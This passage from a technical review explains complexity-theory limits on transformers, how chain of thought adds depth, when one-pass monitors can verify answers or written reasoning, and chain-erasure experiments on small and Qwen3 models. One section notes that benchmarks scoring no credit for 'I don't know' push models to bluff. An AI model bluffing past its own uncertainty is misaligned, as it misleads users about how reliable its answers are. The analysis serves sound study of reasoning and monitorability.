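Sikka and Sikka expect reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, to have the same limitation. They argue that each token still comes from a limited computation, and that models may write far fewer tokens than hard tasks require.

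The limit on each token matters little if the model can divide the task into small steps, which is how every computer works. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a small example. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. (Part of the difficulty was that these models read words as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", and not as letters.)

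The objection about the number of tokens is stronger. A model limited to writing 100,000 tokens cannot work through a billion steps in text. But an agent can write a short program and run it on an ordinary computer, and the theorem applies only to operations inside the network. Sikka and Sikka mention such combined systems as a way around the limit.

Lower bounds on running time also apply only to the hardest inputs. The bound for Presburger arithmetic guarantees that some statements of each length are hard, but a model could still be right about every statement anyone asks it to judge. And a model that lacks the time to decide a statement can decline to answer rather than state a falsehood.

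### A truth that contradicts every model

Xu and colleagues reach a more general conclusion without counting steps. They represent the truth as a function f that gives the one correct answer to each question. They say a model hallucinates if, however long it trains, it disagrees with f on at least one question. Their proof is a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

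1. List all the models in some class, such as those that run in polynomial time. Each stage of a model's training counts as a separate model. The list is infinite, but a computer can generate it.
2. List all possible questions.
3. Make a table in which row i contains model i's answers.
4. Go down the diagonal, and define the truth about question i as anything other than model i's answer to it.
5. Model i is then wrong about question i, so every model on the list is wrong about something.

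In this small example, all the answers are numbers.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Model 1 | 2 | **7** | 5 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 0 | **5** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | **2** |
| Truth: diagonal answer plus 1 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Truth: 1 more than the largest answer down to the diagonal | 5 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With the truth in the fifth row, models 0 and 1 are still right about question 3. The last row prevents this because its answer to question i differs from the answers of all models from 0 to i. Model 2 is then wrong about question 2 and every later question, and every other model also makes infinitely many errors.

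Xu and colleagues infer that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating, so a model that checks its own reasoning cannot eliminate its errors. They exempt models that receive outside help, such as a database, and models that never answer a question outside their training data.

The argument is weak because its definition of the truth depends on the models. A pocket calculator also hallucinates if we define the truth so that 2 + 2 = 5, but this does not make it unreliable at arithmetic. The theorem guarantees that, for each model, there is some way to define the correct answers that makes the model wrong, but it gives no reason to think that these are the actual correct answers to questions about chemistry or law.

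Even infinitely many errors can be rare. Suppose you toss a coin until it lands heads, and count the tails. Infinitely many counts are 20 or higher, but the chance of getting one of them is about one in a million. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) use this point to reply to Xu and colleagues in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They first strengthen the negative result, proving that there is a single truth on which every computable model makes infinitely many errors. They then prove that, whatever the truth is and however often each question comes up, enough correct training data can make the probability of an error as small as desired.

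The model in Suzuki and colleagues' proof memorises answers. It stores the answer to every question in its training data below a certain length, chosen so that few questions are longer. With enough data, it has already stored the answer to nearly every question it receives. The amount of data needed is impractically large, since there are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty letters, and they show that no method can do much better without assumptions about language. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how often real models will be wrong, but it does show that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors people see in practice. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that whether a very small chance of error is acceptable depends on the application.

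The memorising model also has an effective monitor. It looks up each question, and returns a blank if it has no stored answer.

### Predicting one's own answer

The diagonal argument also limits self-prediction. Suppose a program must answer yes or no. It first runs a predictor of its own answer, then gives the opposite answer. The predictor is wrong, however powerful it is. A predictor that simulated the whole program would never finish, because the simulation would include the predictor, which would start another simulation, and so on.

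This happens only because the program reads the prediction and acts against it. If the prediction is hidden from the program, anyone can predict a deterministic program by running a copy of it on the same input. Predicting a probability can succeed even when the program acts against the prediction. For example, if the program answers "yes" with probability 1 − p when the predicted probability of "yes" is p, a prediction of 50% is correct.

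Judging whether an answer is right is a different problem, because the truth does not usually depend on the judgment. The chemical symbol for gold is Au whether or not a model trusts its answer. Estimating an error rate is easier still. If a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions of some kind and gets 900 right, its error rate on such questions is 10%, give or take about two percentage points. This estimate does not require predicting any particular answer, and one contrary question in a million would not noticeably change it. Like model A's confidence, it provides calibration but no discrimination.

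### When a program can answer "I don't know"

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) proves limits on checking for problems that look much more ordinary. In one, a patient needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest possible time from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ per second. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, the best plan is two seconds of the faster treatment. If the rates are equal, every way of splitting the dose takes the same time.

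The difficulty comes from how the rates are represented. Bastounis and colleagues allow each rate to be given as a program that outputs it to any requested precision. Suppose both programs have output 0.5 followed by a thousand zeros. The rates may be equal, or they may differ at the next digit, and requesting more digits may never settle which is true. The question would be trivial if the rates were given as ordinary fractions.

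Many programs describe the same number, so each problem has many equivalent descriptions. In the paper's sense, a system reasons consistently if being right about one description means being right about all the equivalent ones. The paper proves the following for certain collections of such problems.

- If each problem has only one permitted description, some program solves all of them. On other descriptions it may run forever, but it never gives a wrong answer.
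- Any program that must answer every description is wrong about infinitely many of them, however much time and memory it has. Someone with its code can write a question that it gets wrong, using at most 3,300 more characters than the code itself (in the programming language MATLAB).
- No checker that always gives a verdict can catch all the errors of such a program, even with access to a correct solution. A problem may have several correct solutions, and knowing one does not reveal whether another is also correct.
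- A checker that uses randomness cannot have a better than 50% chance of being right on every description.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude from the last result that an AI cannot be "almost sure" of its answers. If a randomised checker were right more than half the time on each input, a program without randomness could work through the possible coin tosses until one verdict accounted for more than half of the probability. That verdict would be right, so the program would be a perfect checker. But the result rules out only a guarantee that covers every description. A checker could still be right on 95% of the descriptions that people write.

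They also prove a positive result. A program can take any description and a time limit, and within that limit output either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". For the two treatments, it could request more and more digits of each rate. It would eventually determine which rate is larger if they differ, but would output "I don't know" at every time limit if they are equal. The program can answer any problem that has a single solution, given a long enough limit. The limit is necessary because no program without one can answer all the problems that have a single solution and output "I don't know" for the rest.

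A single forward pass is like a program with a fixed time limit. It could confirm some answers and leave the rest undecided, and a model that ran more passes could leave fewer undecided.

### Judging validity and admitting ignorance

Kalai and colleagues take a statistical approach. They study base models, which have learned only to predict text, and relate generating true statements to judging whether a statement is valid.

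Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Any base model can serve as a judge if we approve the statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in E. The test for this judge contains equal shares of valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in generating ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ.

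Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the approved statements and their share of the training distribution. Training a base model tends to make δ small. A small δ doesn't require knowledge, since a model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

The proof considers the two ways in which the judge can be wrong.

1. It may approve an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates an approved one with a probability above 1/|E|. Approved errors therefore contribute at least twice as much to the error rate in generating as to the error rate in judging.
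2. It may reject a valid statement. The model generates each rejected statement with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. But the rejected statements as a group must have nearly the same probability in the model as in the training distribution, with a difference of only δ. Errors must make up the rest.

A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the judge is wrong on 10% of the test and δ is close to zero, the model must give a wrong date at least 19% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

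The inequality also implies that if a base model rarely errs and δ and |V|/|E| are small, its probabilities must separate valid statements from random errors well. But this does not mean the model can recognise its own errors. These are often falsehoods it considers likely, such as a plausible but wrong date, which are harder for it to reject than random errors.

Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable after further training. A system that combined a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and output "I don't know" whenever neither applied, would never hallucinate. It would have a large δ because it would not reproduce the distribution of ordinary text, but most users don't need it to.

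Recognising that a question is too hard can take much less computation than answering it. For example, a model asked "What is the decryption of h?", where h is a securely encrypted message, will almost always be wrong if it tries to answer without the key. To reply "I don't know", it only has to recognise the type of question. Partial knowledge makes monitoring harder. A model that knows no Māori can decline every question in that language, but one that knows some has to work out which questions it can answer.

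Models may also guess because training rewards it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only raise the score. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer would earn one point, a wrong one would lose nine, and "I don't know" would score zero. A model with a chance c of being right would expect 10c − 9 points from answering, which is above zero only if c exceeds 90%. A model that bluffs under the usual scoring may therefore be monitoring its uncertainty without using it to control its answers, so its bluffing is not evidence that a fixed-depth network cannot detect its own uncertainty.

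The impossibility proofs rule out only a monitor that gives a verdict on every question in every task and is never wrong. A monitor can still be useful if it declines some questions and makes occasional mistakes, and the proofs do not show how often it would have to do either on the questions people ask.

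## Theorems on chain of thought and self-checking

The limit on monitoring shuffles of five cards applies to any fixed number of forward passes. A network that writes a chain of thought runs one pass per token, so the number of passes can grow with the size of the problem.

### How a written token adds depth

Lower layers cannot use a result from a higher layer within the same forward pass, but if the network writes the result as a token, every layer can use it in the next pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero.

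A fixed-depth network can provably simulate any circuit with T gates if it writes roughly T tokens. It writes the value of one gate at a time, in an order that puts every gate after its inputs. To evaluate "(NOT x₁) AND x₂", it first writes the value of NOT x₁, then combines that value with x₂ in the next pass.

1. The position encoding, which tells the network where a token stands in the text, also supplies the type of the next gate and the locations of its inputs.
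2. Attention fetches the input values from the prompt or from tokens already written.
3. The feed-forward stage computes the gate, and the network writes the result.

A few layers are enough for a circuit of any depth. The construction stores each number in a constant number of bits, but its vectors need about log n entries to give each position its own code. Its drawback is that the position encodings contain the circuit's design, so each input length needs a different network.

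Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) avoid this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* by simulating a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each token records one step of the machine. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that the difficult part is working out which symbol the machine is now reading. The network adds up the machine's past moves to find its position on the tape, looks for the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol it wrote.

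### What chains of each length can solve

This table gives the known results for networks with log precision and inputs of length n.

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the network can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | All regular languages, including the word problem for five cards, but nothing that takes much more than n² steps |
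| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

Chains of length log n add little computational power because there are few possible chains. Suppose n is 1,000 and every token is a 0 or a 1. A chain of ten tokens has only 1,024 possible versions. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether the network would produce each token after the ones before it. If the network always picks its most probable token, exactly one version passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that networks with such chains stay within TC0 at log precision (for numbers without an exponent) and within AC0 at constant precision. A chain of 1,000 tokens would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions, far too many to check.

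A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading each string once. Five cards have 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states can track their current order through a series of shuffles. A network can do the same by writing down the order after each shuffle.

The result for P assumes an idealised form of attention, in which each head divides its attention equally among the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest, whereas softmax gives every position some weight. Merrill and Sabharwal also exclude the current position from attention and let the network normalise part of a vector separately. They need these assumptions only to show that a network can solve the problems, and the upper limits on its power hold without them. The construction by Li and colleagues uses softmax and also covers every problem in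 P, but needs a different network for each input length.

### Checking a written list of shuffles

The moves P and Q from earlier cycle the first three and the last three places, respectively, in a row of five cards. A network has to find the result of doing P, doing Q, undoing P and then undoing Q. The table shows a correct chain of thought and one with an error in line 3.

| Line | Move | Correct chain | Chain with a slip | Does the line in the faulty chain follow from the one above? |
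|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | A B C D E | A B C D E | |
| 1 | Do P | C A B D E | C A B D E | Yes |
| 2 | Do Q | C A E B D | C A E B D | Yes |
| 3 | Undo P | A E C B D | A C E B D | **No** |
| 4 | Undo Q | A E B D C | A C B D E | Yes |

One forward pass can check the whole chain, however long it is.

1. At each line, attention fetches the previous line and the move.
2. A lookup table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries gives the order that the move should produce.
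3. The network compares this with the order on the line and marks any mismatch.
4. A later layer looks for marks across all the lines, and the network approves the chain if there are none.

One proof by He and colleagues uses a check of this kind. The test for each line has a fixed size and a single AND gate combines the results, so the check needs no majority gates and lies in AC0. AC0 circuits can therefore verify a written solution to a problem that is probably outside TC0, even though they cannot compute whether the number of 1s in a string is odd.

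If every line follows from the one before it, the last line must be right. The monitor therefore never approves a wrong final order, and it rejects a right one only if two or more errors cancel out. When the same network answers in a single pass, its monitor approves right and wrong answers to long lists at almost the same rate. This doesn't contradict the limit on shallow circuits, because writing a chain for n shuffles takes at least n passes, so the whole procedure is no longer shallow.

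The same pass can also repair the slip. Every line after the slip is wrong, but comparing the first wrong line with the last line still shows the combined effect of the remaining moves, and applying that effect to the corrected line gives the right final order. This would take no more depth if a thousand moves followed line 3 instead of one. The method extends to any fixed number of slips, so for this task a single pass is enough for metacognitive control as well as monitoring.

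This counterexample shows that suitable weights exist, but a trained network may not have them. If its lookup table has a wrong entry, that entry could cause the network to write a wrong line and then approve it. This kind of monitor catches occasional slips, such as when the program samples an unlikely token, but not mistakes that the network makes consistently.

### Records whose steps are easy to check

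The method works for any computation that a network can record in small steps. Each recorded gate value in a circuit has to follow from the gate's inputs, and each recorded step of a Turing machine has to follow from the machine's state and the symbol it is reading. A shallow pass can compute any of these steps, and it can check all of them in parallel when the whole record is available. For every problem in P, a network could therefore write a polynomial-length solution and then verify it in one pass.

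Ordinary prose is harder to check because its steps vary in size. A solution may state that "a routine calculation gives x = 312", and confirming this may mean doing the calculation. The same problem arises if a network records the order of the cards only after every hundred shuffles, since checking a line then means working through all hundred. If the number of shuffles between lines grows with the length of the list, checking a line becomes as hard as the original task.

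Prose also has no complete set of rules for what follows from what. A sentence may depend on an unstated fact or on an earlier sentence it doesn't identify. Reasoning models often abandon an attempt and start again, so a checker has to work out which lines still count. If it rejected every chain that contained a false statement, it would reject many correct answers. A model that misreads the prompt can also reason correctly from the first line on and still answer the wrong question. Formal proof languages avoid many of these difficulties by requiring each step to follow from stated premises under fixed rules.

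Developers use process reward models to score the individual steps of a written solution. He et al. explain that a scorer that reads the solution in one pass can check a step only if a shallow computation can derive it from the input and a bounded number of earlier steps. If a step leaves out serial work, the scorer would have to redo that work. A scorer that first writes out its own reasoning does not have this limit, but each verdict then takes many more passes.

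### Removing, imitating and reading a chain

He and colleagues prove three theorems, which they call Necessity, Depth and Locality, about chains of thought. The theorems hold for every fixed-depth transformer with log precision, however it was trained and whether or not people can understand the chain.

**Necessity.** Suppose someone replaces a model's chain of thought with text that does not depend on the chain's contents, such as a row of dots or the question repeated. The model's accuracy cannot exceed the task's ceiling, because the passes that wrote the chain no longer affect the answer. The answer depends only on a shallow replacement and one more pass.

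A one-pass monitor that sees the question and the answer but not the chain has a similar problem. Suppose a model with a chain solves nearly every list of even shuffles, its errors fall on lists at random, and each wrong answer is a random element. We could then build a solver that shows the monitor a random element in place of the model's answer, keeps it if the monitor approves, and otherwise picks a different one. By the earlier calculation for sixty possible answers, this solver's accuracy is (1 + a − b)/60, where a and b are the shares of right and wrong answers that the monitor approves. Because the solver is shallow, the ceiling again forces a and b to be almost equal on long lists. The monitor therefore has almost no information about whether the answer is right, although it could verify the solution perfectly if it saw the chain.

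**Depth.** If a model's accuracy exceeds the ceiling, shallow computations cannot reproduce its chains, even approximately. He and colleagues measure the difference between two ways of writing chains by the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of chains. Averaged over inputs, the difference between the model and any shallow imitation is at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that is always right about long lists of even shuffles, it is at least 59/60, or about 98%. The proof replaces the model's chain with the imitation. A close imitation would preserve most of the model's accuracy, but Necessity limits accuracy with a shallow imitation to the ceiling.

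A monitor without the chain therefore cannot reconstruct it in one pass. A network also cannot answer first and then write a genuine derivation in a fixed number of passes.

**Locality.** Once the chain is complete, the model computes the answer in a single pass. A shallow circuit given the question and the chain can therefore find the right answer at least as often as the model does. A monitor can also use this pass to detect an answer that does not match the chain, for example if the last line is A E B D C but the model reports A B C D E. An answer that matches the chain can still be wrong if the chain contains a mistake.

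For yes-or-no tasks, the argument about reversing rejected answers implies a more general limit. A one-pass monitor reading the chain cannot judge answers correctly more often than the best shallow circuit reading the same chain can produce correct answers. In some cases, that circuit is far more accurate than the model. For example, if a model made exactly one slip in every list of shuffles, its answers would all be wrong, but a shallow circuit could correct every one. If no shallow circuit can get more right answers from the chain than the model does, a one-pass monitor can be no more accurate overall than one that always approves.

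### How long a chain has to be

If TC0 and NC1 differ, a chain for the card task must grow faster than log n, because shorter chains leave the network in TC0. The Depth theorem doesn't establish how much faster. He and colleagues conjecture that the required length is at least proportional to n/log n for every transformer with log precision.

The conjecture fails if the width of the network can grow polynomially with n, as it can in the theorem that places a forward pass in TC0. There are 60^(log n) possible lists of log n even shuffles, which is polynomial in n, so a network of polynomial width can look up the product of such a list in constant depth. A second lookup can combine log n of these products, so one pass can handle (log n)² shuffles and a chain of roughly n/(log n)² tokens is enough. This method is impractical because the first table alone would have about 6 × 10¹⁷ entries for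 n = 1,000. The conjecture may still hold for networks of fixed width.

A stronger lower bound exists for a simpler task and a simpler kind of network. He and colleagues report a proof that if each attention head reads only one position, deciding whether the number of 1s is odd requires a chain of length at least proportional to n.

Shorter chains also make checking harder. If one line covers (log n)² shuffles, the monitor needs the same large tables to verify it. Writing extra steps can therefore be worthwhile if another pass has to check the chain.

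### One network for inputs of every length

In each theorem that reaches P, something besides the chain grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision grow, and Li and colleagues use a different network for each length. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a single transformer with fixed weights and precision cannot do arithmetic correctly on inputs of every length, even with a chain. On very long inputs, the rounded position encodings start to repeat, and small attention weights round to zero.

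They also prove a limit for networks with unlimited precision, if the score of each chosen token must exceed the scores of the alternatives by some fixed margin. In a fixed network with L layers, changing one token of an n-token input, other than the last, changes the output by at most

C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C depends only on the network. This tends to zero as n grows, because attention divides its weight among more and more positions. This doesn't contradict proofs that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, since those let the precision grow or don't require a fixed margin.

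The bound also applies to monitors. If we change one line of a long, correct list of card orders, a fixed network's output for the faulty chain must be almost the same as for the correct one. Its confidence in the right verdict therefore shrinks as the chain gets longer, and rounding eventually hides the difference. The check described above avoids this only because its precision grows with log n. But for a deep network, the bound is too loose to matter in practice. With 32 layers, and ignoring the constant C, it does not fall below 1 until the input has about 10⁶⁸ tokens.

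*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) gives a more encouraging result, that low precision need not prevent long chains of thought if the network is large enough. The construction uses softmax attention with rounded activations and attention weights, and its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for this construction up to contexts of around 10³⁸ tokens.

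Training may still fail to find weights that work on longer inputs. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, study this in an idealised model of learning with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings. In this model, a network is guaranteed to extend a learned chain to longer inputs only if the problem is in TC0. For harder problems, it will fail on some longer inputs. The theorem doesn't rule out learning chains for inputs of the lengths used in training.

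The main obstacles are copying long strings and finding the latest of several entries for the same item. A monitor can have similar trouble, since it must match the 700th line of a chain with the 700th shuffle. Kraus and colleagues propose changing the format so that each item has a unique label and the chain records changes instead of values. If a cell starts at 0, and its entries show two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, it must now contain 1. The network can compute this by counting the changes, without locating the latest entry. With an unlimited supply of labels, a learned simulation of any Turing machine extends to longer inputs in the same idealised model.

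### Summaries and search programs

Long chains take up a lot of memory. In a summarised chain, the model writes a section of reasoning, ends it with a summary, and continues from the summary alone. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that the context then has to hold only the computation's working memory, not its whole history. This helps with searches, which can take many steps but need little memory at any one time. In their experiments, small models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard Sudokus, while models of the same size without summaries failed once the context became too long. Making the models without summaries larger helped, but increasing their precision from 16 to 32 bits made little difference.

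Replacing reasoning steps with a summary makes monitoring harder. If a model makes a mistake and then writes a consistent summary of the result, a later pass has no record of the steps that led to it. The model could avoid this problem by checking each section of its reasoning before discarding it and recording in the summary whether all sections so far have passed.

A program outside the network, called a scaffold or harness, can also store intermediate results. It calls a model repeatedly and chooses each query. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, illustrate this with a map of one-way streets. The model only has to look up whether a street leads directly from one point to another. The program keeps a list of reachable points and extends it until it finds the destination or runs out of streets. No transformer of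 fixed depth with a chain of about log n tokens or fewer can determine on every map whether the destination is reachable, unless TC0 contains the complexity class NL, which most theorists doubt.

The list of points is also useful for monitoring, because it provides evidence for the answer that a bare "yes" or "no" from the same model would not. If the answer is "yes", the program can supply a route, and a single pass can check every street on it in parallel. If the answer is "no", the pass can check that the list contains the start but not the destination, and that no street leads from a point on the list to a point off it. Together, these facts prove there is no route.

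Training the model on the program's output does not necessarily transfer the program's abilities. On competition mathematics, Gai and colleagues reached 43.6% accuracy with 85 calls to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. A copy trained to reproduce the transcripts in a single response levelled off near 36%, but a model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. Longer chains also closed the gap on a separate arithmetic task. Some tasks are beyond any fixed model size or constant number of calls. For these, Qiao and colleagues prove that for any Turing machine, some agent built from finite-precision transformers with an external memory and simple tools can simulate it.

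### Filler tokens, repeated layers and latent reasoning

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, have contents that are fixed in advance. They give the network more positions to process in parallel, but they don't carry intermediate results from the top of the network back to the bottom, so they add width but not depth. According to He and colleagues, fillers can replace a chain of thought only on tasks that a shallow circuit can solve. Li and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain an earlier experiment in which models that wrote only dots did no better than models that answered immediately.

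A looped transformer adds depth by running its activations through the same layers several times. Another form of latent reasoning feeds the final vector of one pass, instead of a token, into the next. The vector carries far more information than a token. He and colleagues show that the ceiling still applies if the number of loops or latent steps is constant. More information per step may reduce the number of steps a task needs, but for tasks such as the card problem, the number of steps must still grow with the input.

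Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare loops and latent steps with written chains, allowing the width to grow polynomially. They prove that (log n)ᵏ loops or latent steps can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, which is like TC0 but allows circuit depth to grow as (log n)ᵏ. With the same number of written tokens, a model can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. Loops can process a whole level of a circuit at once, while the paper's construction for chains writes one gate at a time. For example, a looped network can combine a thousand shuffles in about ten loops by merging them in pairs, while the simple written solution takes a thousand lines.

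Written chains have an advantage when randomness is useful. Xu and Sato show that a chain can sample tokens to estimate the number of solutions to certain problems whose solutions deterministic latent reasoning could not feasibly count exactly.

The methods also differ in what they leave for a monitor to check.

| Method | Does it add sequential depth? | What can a later pass check? |
|---|---|---|
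| Filler tokens | No | No new steps |
| Chain of thought | Yes, one pass per token | All the written steps |
| Summarised chain | Yes, one pass per token | The steps since the last summary |
| Looped layers | Yes, one block of layers per loop | The final activations, unless the network stores earlier ones |
| Latent steps | Yes, one pass per vector | Any vectors that the network keeps |
| Search program | Yes, if each call can depend on earlier ones | Whatever the program stores |

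A looped network with enough loops can check its answer by computing it again and comparing the two results, without a written record. This takes as much depth as solving the task, and it leaves nothing that a separate one-pass monitor could use to verify the answer.

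## Training experiments on tasks of known difficulty

The theorems so far cover every possible setting of a transformer's weights, but training finds only some of them. Lists of shuffles are useful for studying what training finds, because theorists have worked out the limit on what a transformer can do in each version of the task. Nobody knows these limits for natural tasks such as competition mathematics, so similar experiments there are harder to interpret.

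### Small transformers on lists of shuffles

He and colleagues trained small transformers, with 2, 4 or 8 layers, on four tasks. Some models learned to write a chain of thought that gives the running result after every item in the list. Others had to answer in a single pass, but their training included the correct running result at every position, which gives much more guidance than the final answer alone. The table gives approximate results for four-layer models on lists of 128 items.

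| Task | Ceiling | With a chain | With the chain erased | Trained without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns of a sixty-position dial | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Even shuffles of four cards, together with turns of a five-position dial | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 25% |
| All shuffles of five cards | 1.7% | 100% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Even shuffles of five cards | 1.7% | 100% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

To erase a chain, the experimenters let the model finish writing it, then replaced it with filler, random tokens or a fixed template before the model answered. On even shuffles of five cards, this always reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing.

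Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, did not change this result. He and colleagues partly trained some models to write chains for lists of 32 shuffles, then applied three standard reinforcement learning methods. The models ended at 71% to 80% accuracy with their chains and 1.4% to 1.9% without them.

Without a chain, two-layer models computed the running result of a list of even shuffles correctly for about the first 8 shuffles, four-layer models for about 30, and eight-layer models for about 110. Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly quadrupled the number of shuffles a model could handle. All of these models failed on longer lists, as the theory predicts any network of fixed depth eventually must.

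He and colleagues measured the models' answers but not their confidence. The theory suggests that these models also could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones on long lists, but nobody has tested this here.

### Where training falls short of the ceiling

On the four-card task, the models without a chain were right only a quarter of the time, although 100% accuracy is possible. They had learned the part of the answer that does not depend on order, which narrowed the sixty possible answers to four, and they guessed among those. A shallow circuit can compute the rest, but training did not produce one.

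Models without a chain of thought did even worse when they were trained only on the final answer. They did no better than guessing on any of the four tasks, even when the dial was turned only eight times.

Shorter chains also failed when He and colleagues trained four-layer models to write the running result only after every second shuffle, every fourth, and so on. These models did no better than guessing, while models that wrote every result were always right. The training is a likelier cause than insufficient depth, because other four-layer models could combine about 30 shuffles in one pass, and combining two at a time should not need more layers than that.

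Training could also fail to find a good monitor. A one-pass monitor could judge every answer on the four-card task if it contained the circuit that solves the task, but training did not find that circuit even with the correct answer provided at every position.

Training can also produce chains that work only on short lists. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, can teach a one-layer transformer to track one card through a list of shuffles by writing the card's position after each shuffle. In the experiments, models that learned this task with five cards did poorly on lists much longer than those in training, while models that tracked a six-position dial were nearly perfect at such lengths.

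The paper attributes the difference to attention, which must find the right entry in the list at each step. Only one turn moves the dial from one given position to another, but 24 of the 120 shuffles move a card from the first place to the third. Similar entries interfere with attention, and this gets worse as the list grows. Self-training largely solved the problem. In each round, the model generated chains for lists twice as long as before and trained on them. After several rounds, it did as well with cards as with the dial.

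### Erasing the chains of larger models

He and colleagues also tested the open Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on even shuffles of five cards. The prompt described the shuffles in words, as rotations of an object, and explained what each rotation does. With a chain of up to 2,048 tokens, the largest model was right on 62% of lists of four rotations, 29% of lists of eight and 4% of lists of sixteen. With filler in place of the chain, no model exceeded 3% at any length.

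Depth cannot be the reason for this result, since a four-layer transformer trained on the task can combine thirty shuffles in one pass. The same thing also happened with turns of a dial, where the ceiling is 100%. On lists of four turns, the largest model fell from 60% to 1%. He and colleagues had expected filler to do little harm there, and they acknowledge that they were wrong. The Qwen3 models worked through every list step by step, so erasing the chain removed the only method they used.

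A fall in accuracy therefore shows that a model relies on its chain, not that the task requires one. The same caution applies to the mathematics experiments, which used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and problems from two years of the AIME, an American high-school contest. The experimenters let each model finish its chain, edited the text, and then made the model answer immediately.

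On MATH-500, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On AIME, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, fell by 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 on the 2025 problems. The remaining accuracy reflects what these models could answer immediately, and a different model of the same depth might answer more.

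Keeping the beginning of the chain gave more information. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME problems.

| Share of the chain kept | Accuracy | Problems where the kept part already contains the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 38% |
| 75% | 60% | 68% |

The model's accuracy roughly matched how often its input already contained the answer. Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model or benchmark. The final pass therefore seems to copy a stated answer, whether or not it is correct, without checking that each step follows from the one before. However, a check that ignored sentence order could also be unaffected by the shuffling.

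Shuffling the individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing the chain, although the right answer still appeared somewhere in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts. He and colleagues suggest that recovering the answer would require too many sequential steps. But they also prove that two models can produce identical chains and respond to shuffling in opposite ways, so the drop may only reflect how these models process shuffled text.

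### Multiplication and knowing when to calculate

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from arithmetic, arguing that language models have a "computational split-brain syndrome" in which they explain procedures correctly but cannot reliably carry them out. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, but when asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method and worked through the same comparison correctly.

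Zhang argues that a forward pass cannot multiply because attention can only average the vectors it receives. The feed-forward stages would then have to supply the answer to 43 × 78, which is 3354, and Zhang believes that training makes them memorise such answers instead of learning a method. To test this, Zhang gave LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, ten multiplications and ten additions, and compared the activations at each layer with those at the last layer. The similarity rose gradually from about 0.07 to 0.48 for both operations.

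This does not distinguish memory from calculation. Each layer adds to the result of the layer before, so the activations would tend to approach their final values either way. Zhang also mistakenly claims that carrying digits puts multiplication outside TC0. Models may well be bad at long multiplication, but the cause would have to be the weights learned in training or the size of the network, not its fixed depth.

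Further evidence comes from 250 arithmetic problems, each written three ways, as an instruction, an equation and a short story. LLaMA-2 represented the instructions in a separate region from the equations and stories. Zhang infers that the model stores explanations apart from the ability to calculate. But instructions also use different words from equations, which could produce the same separation.

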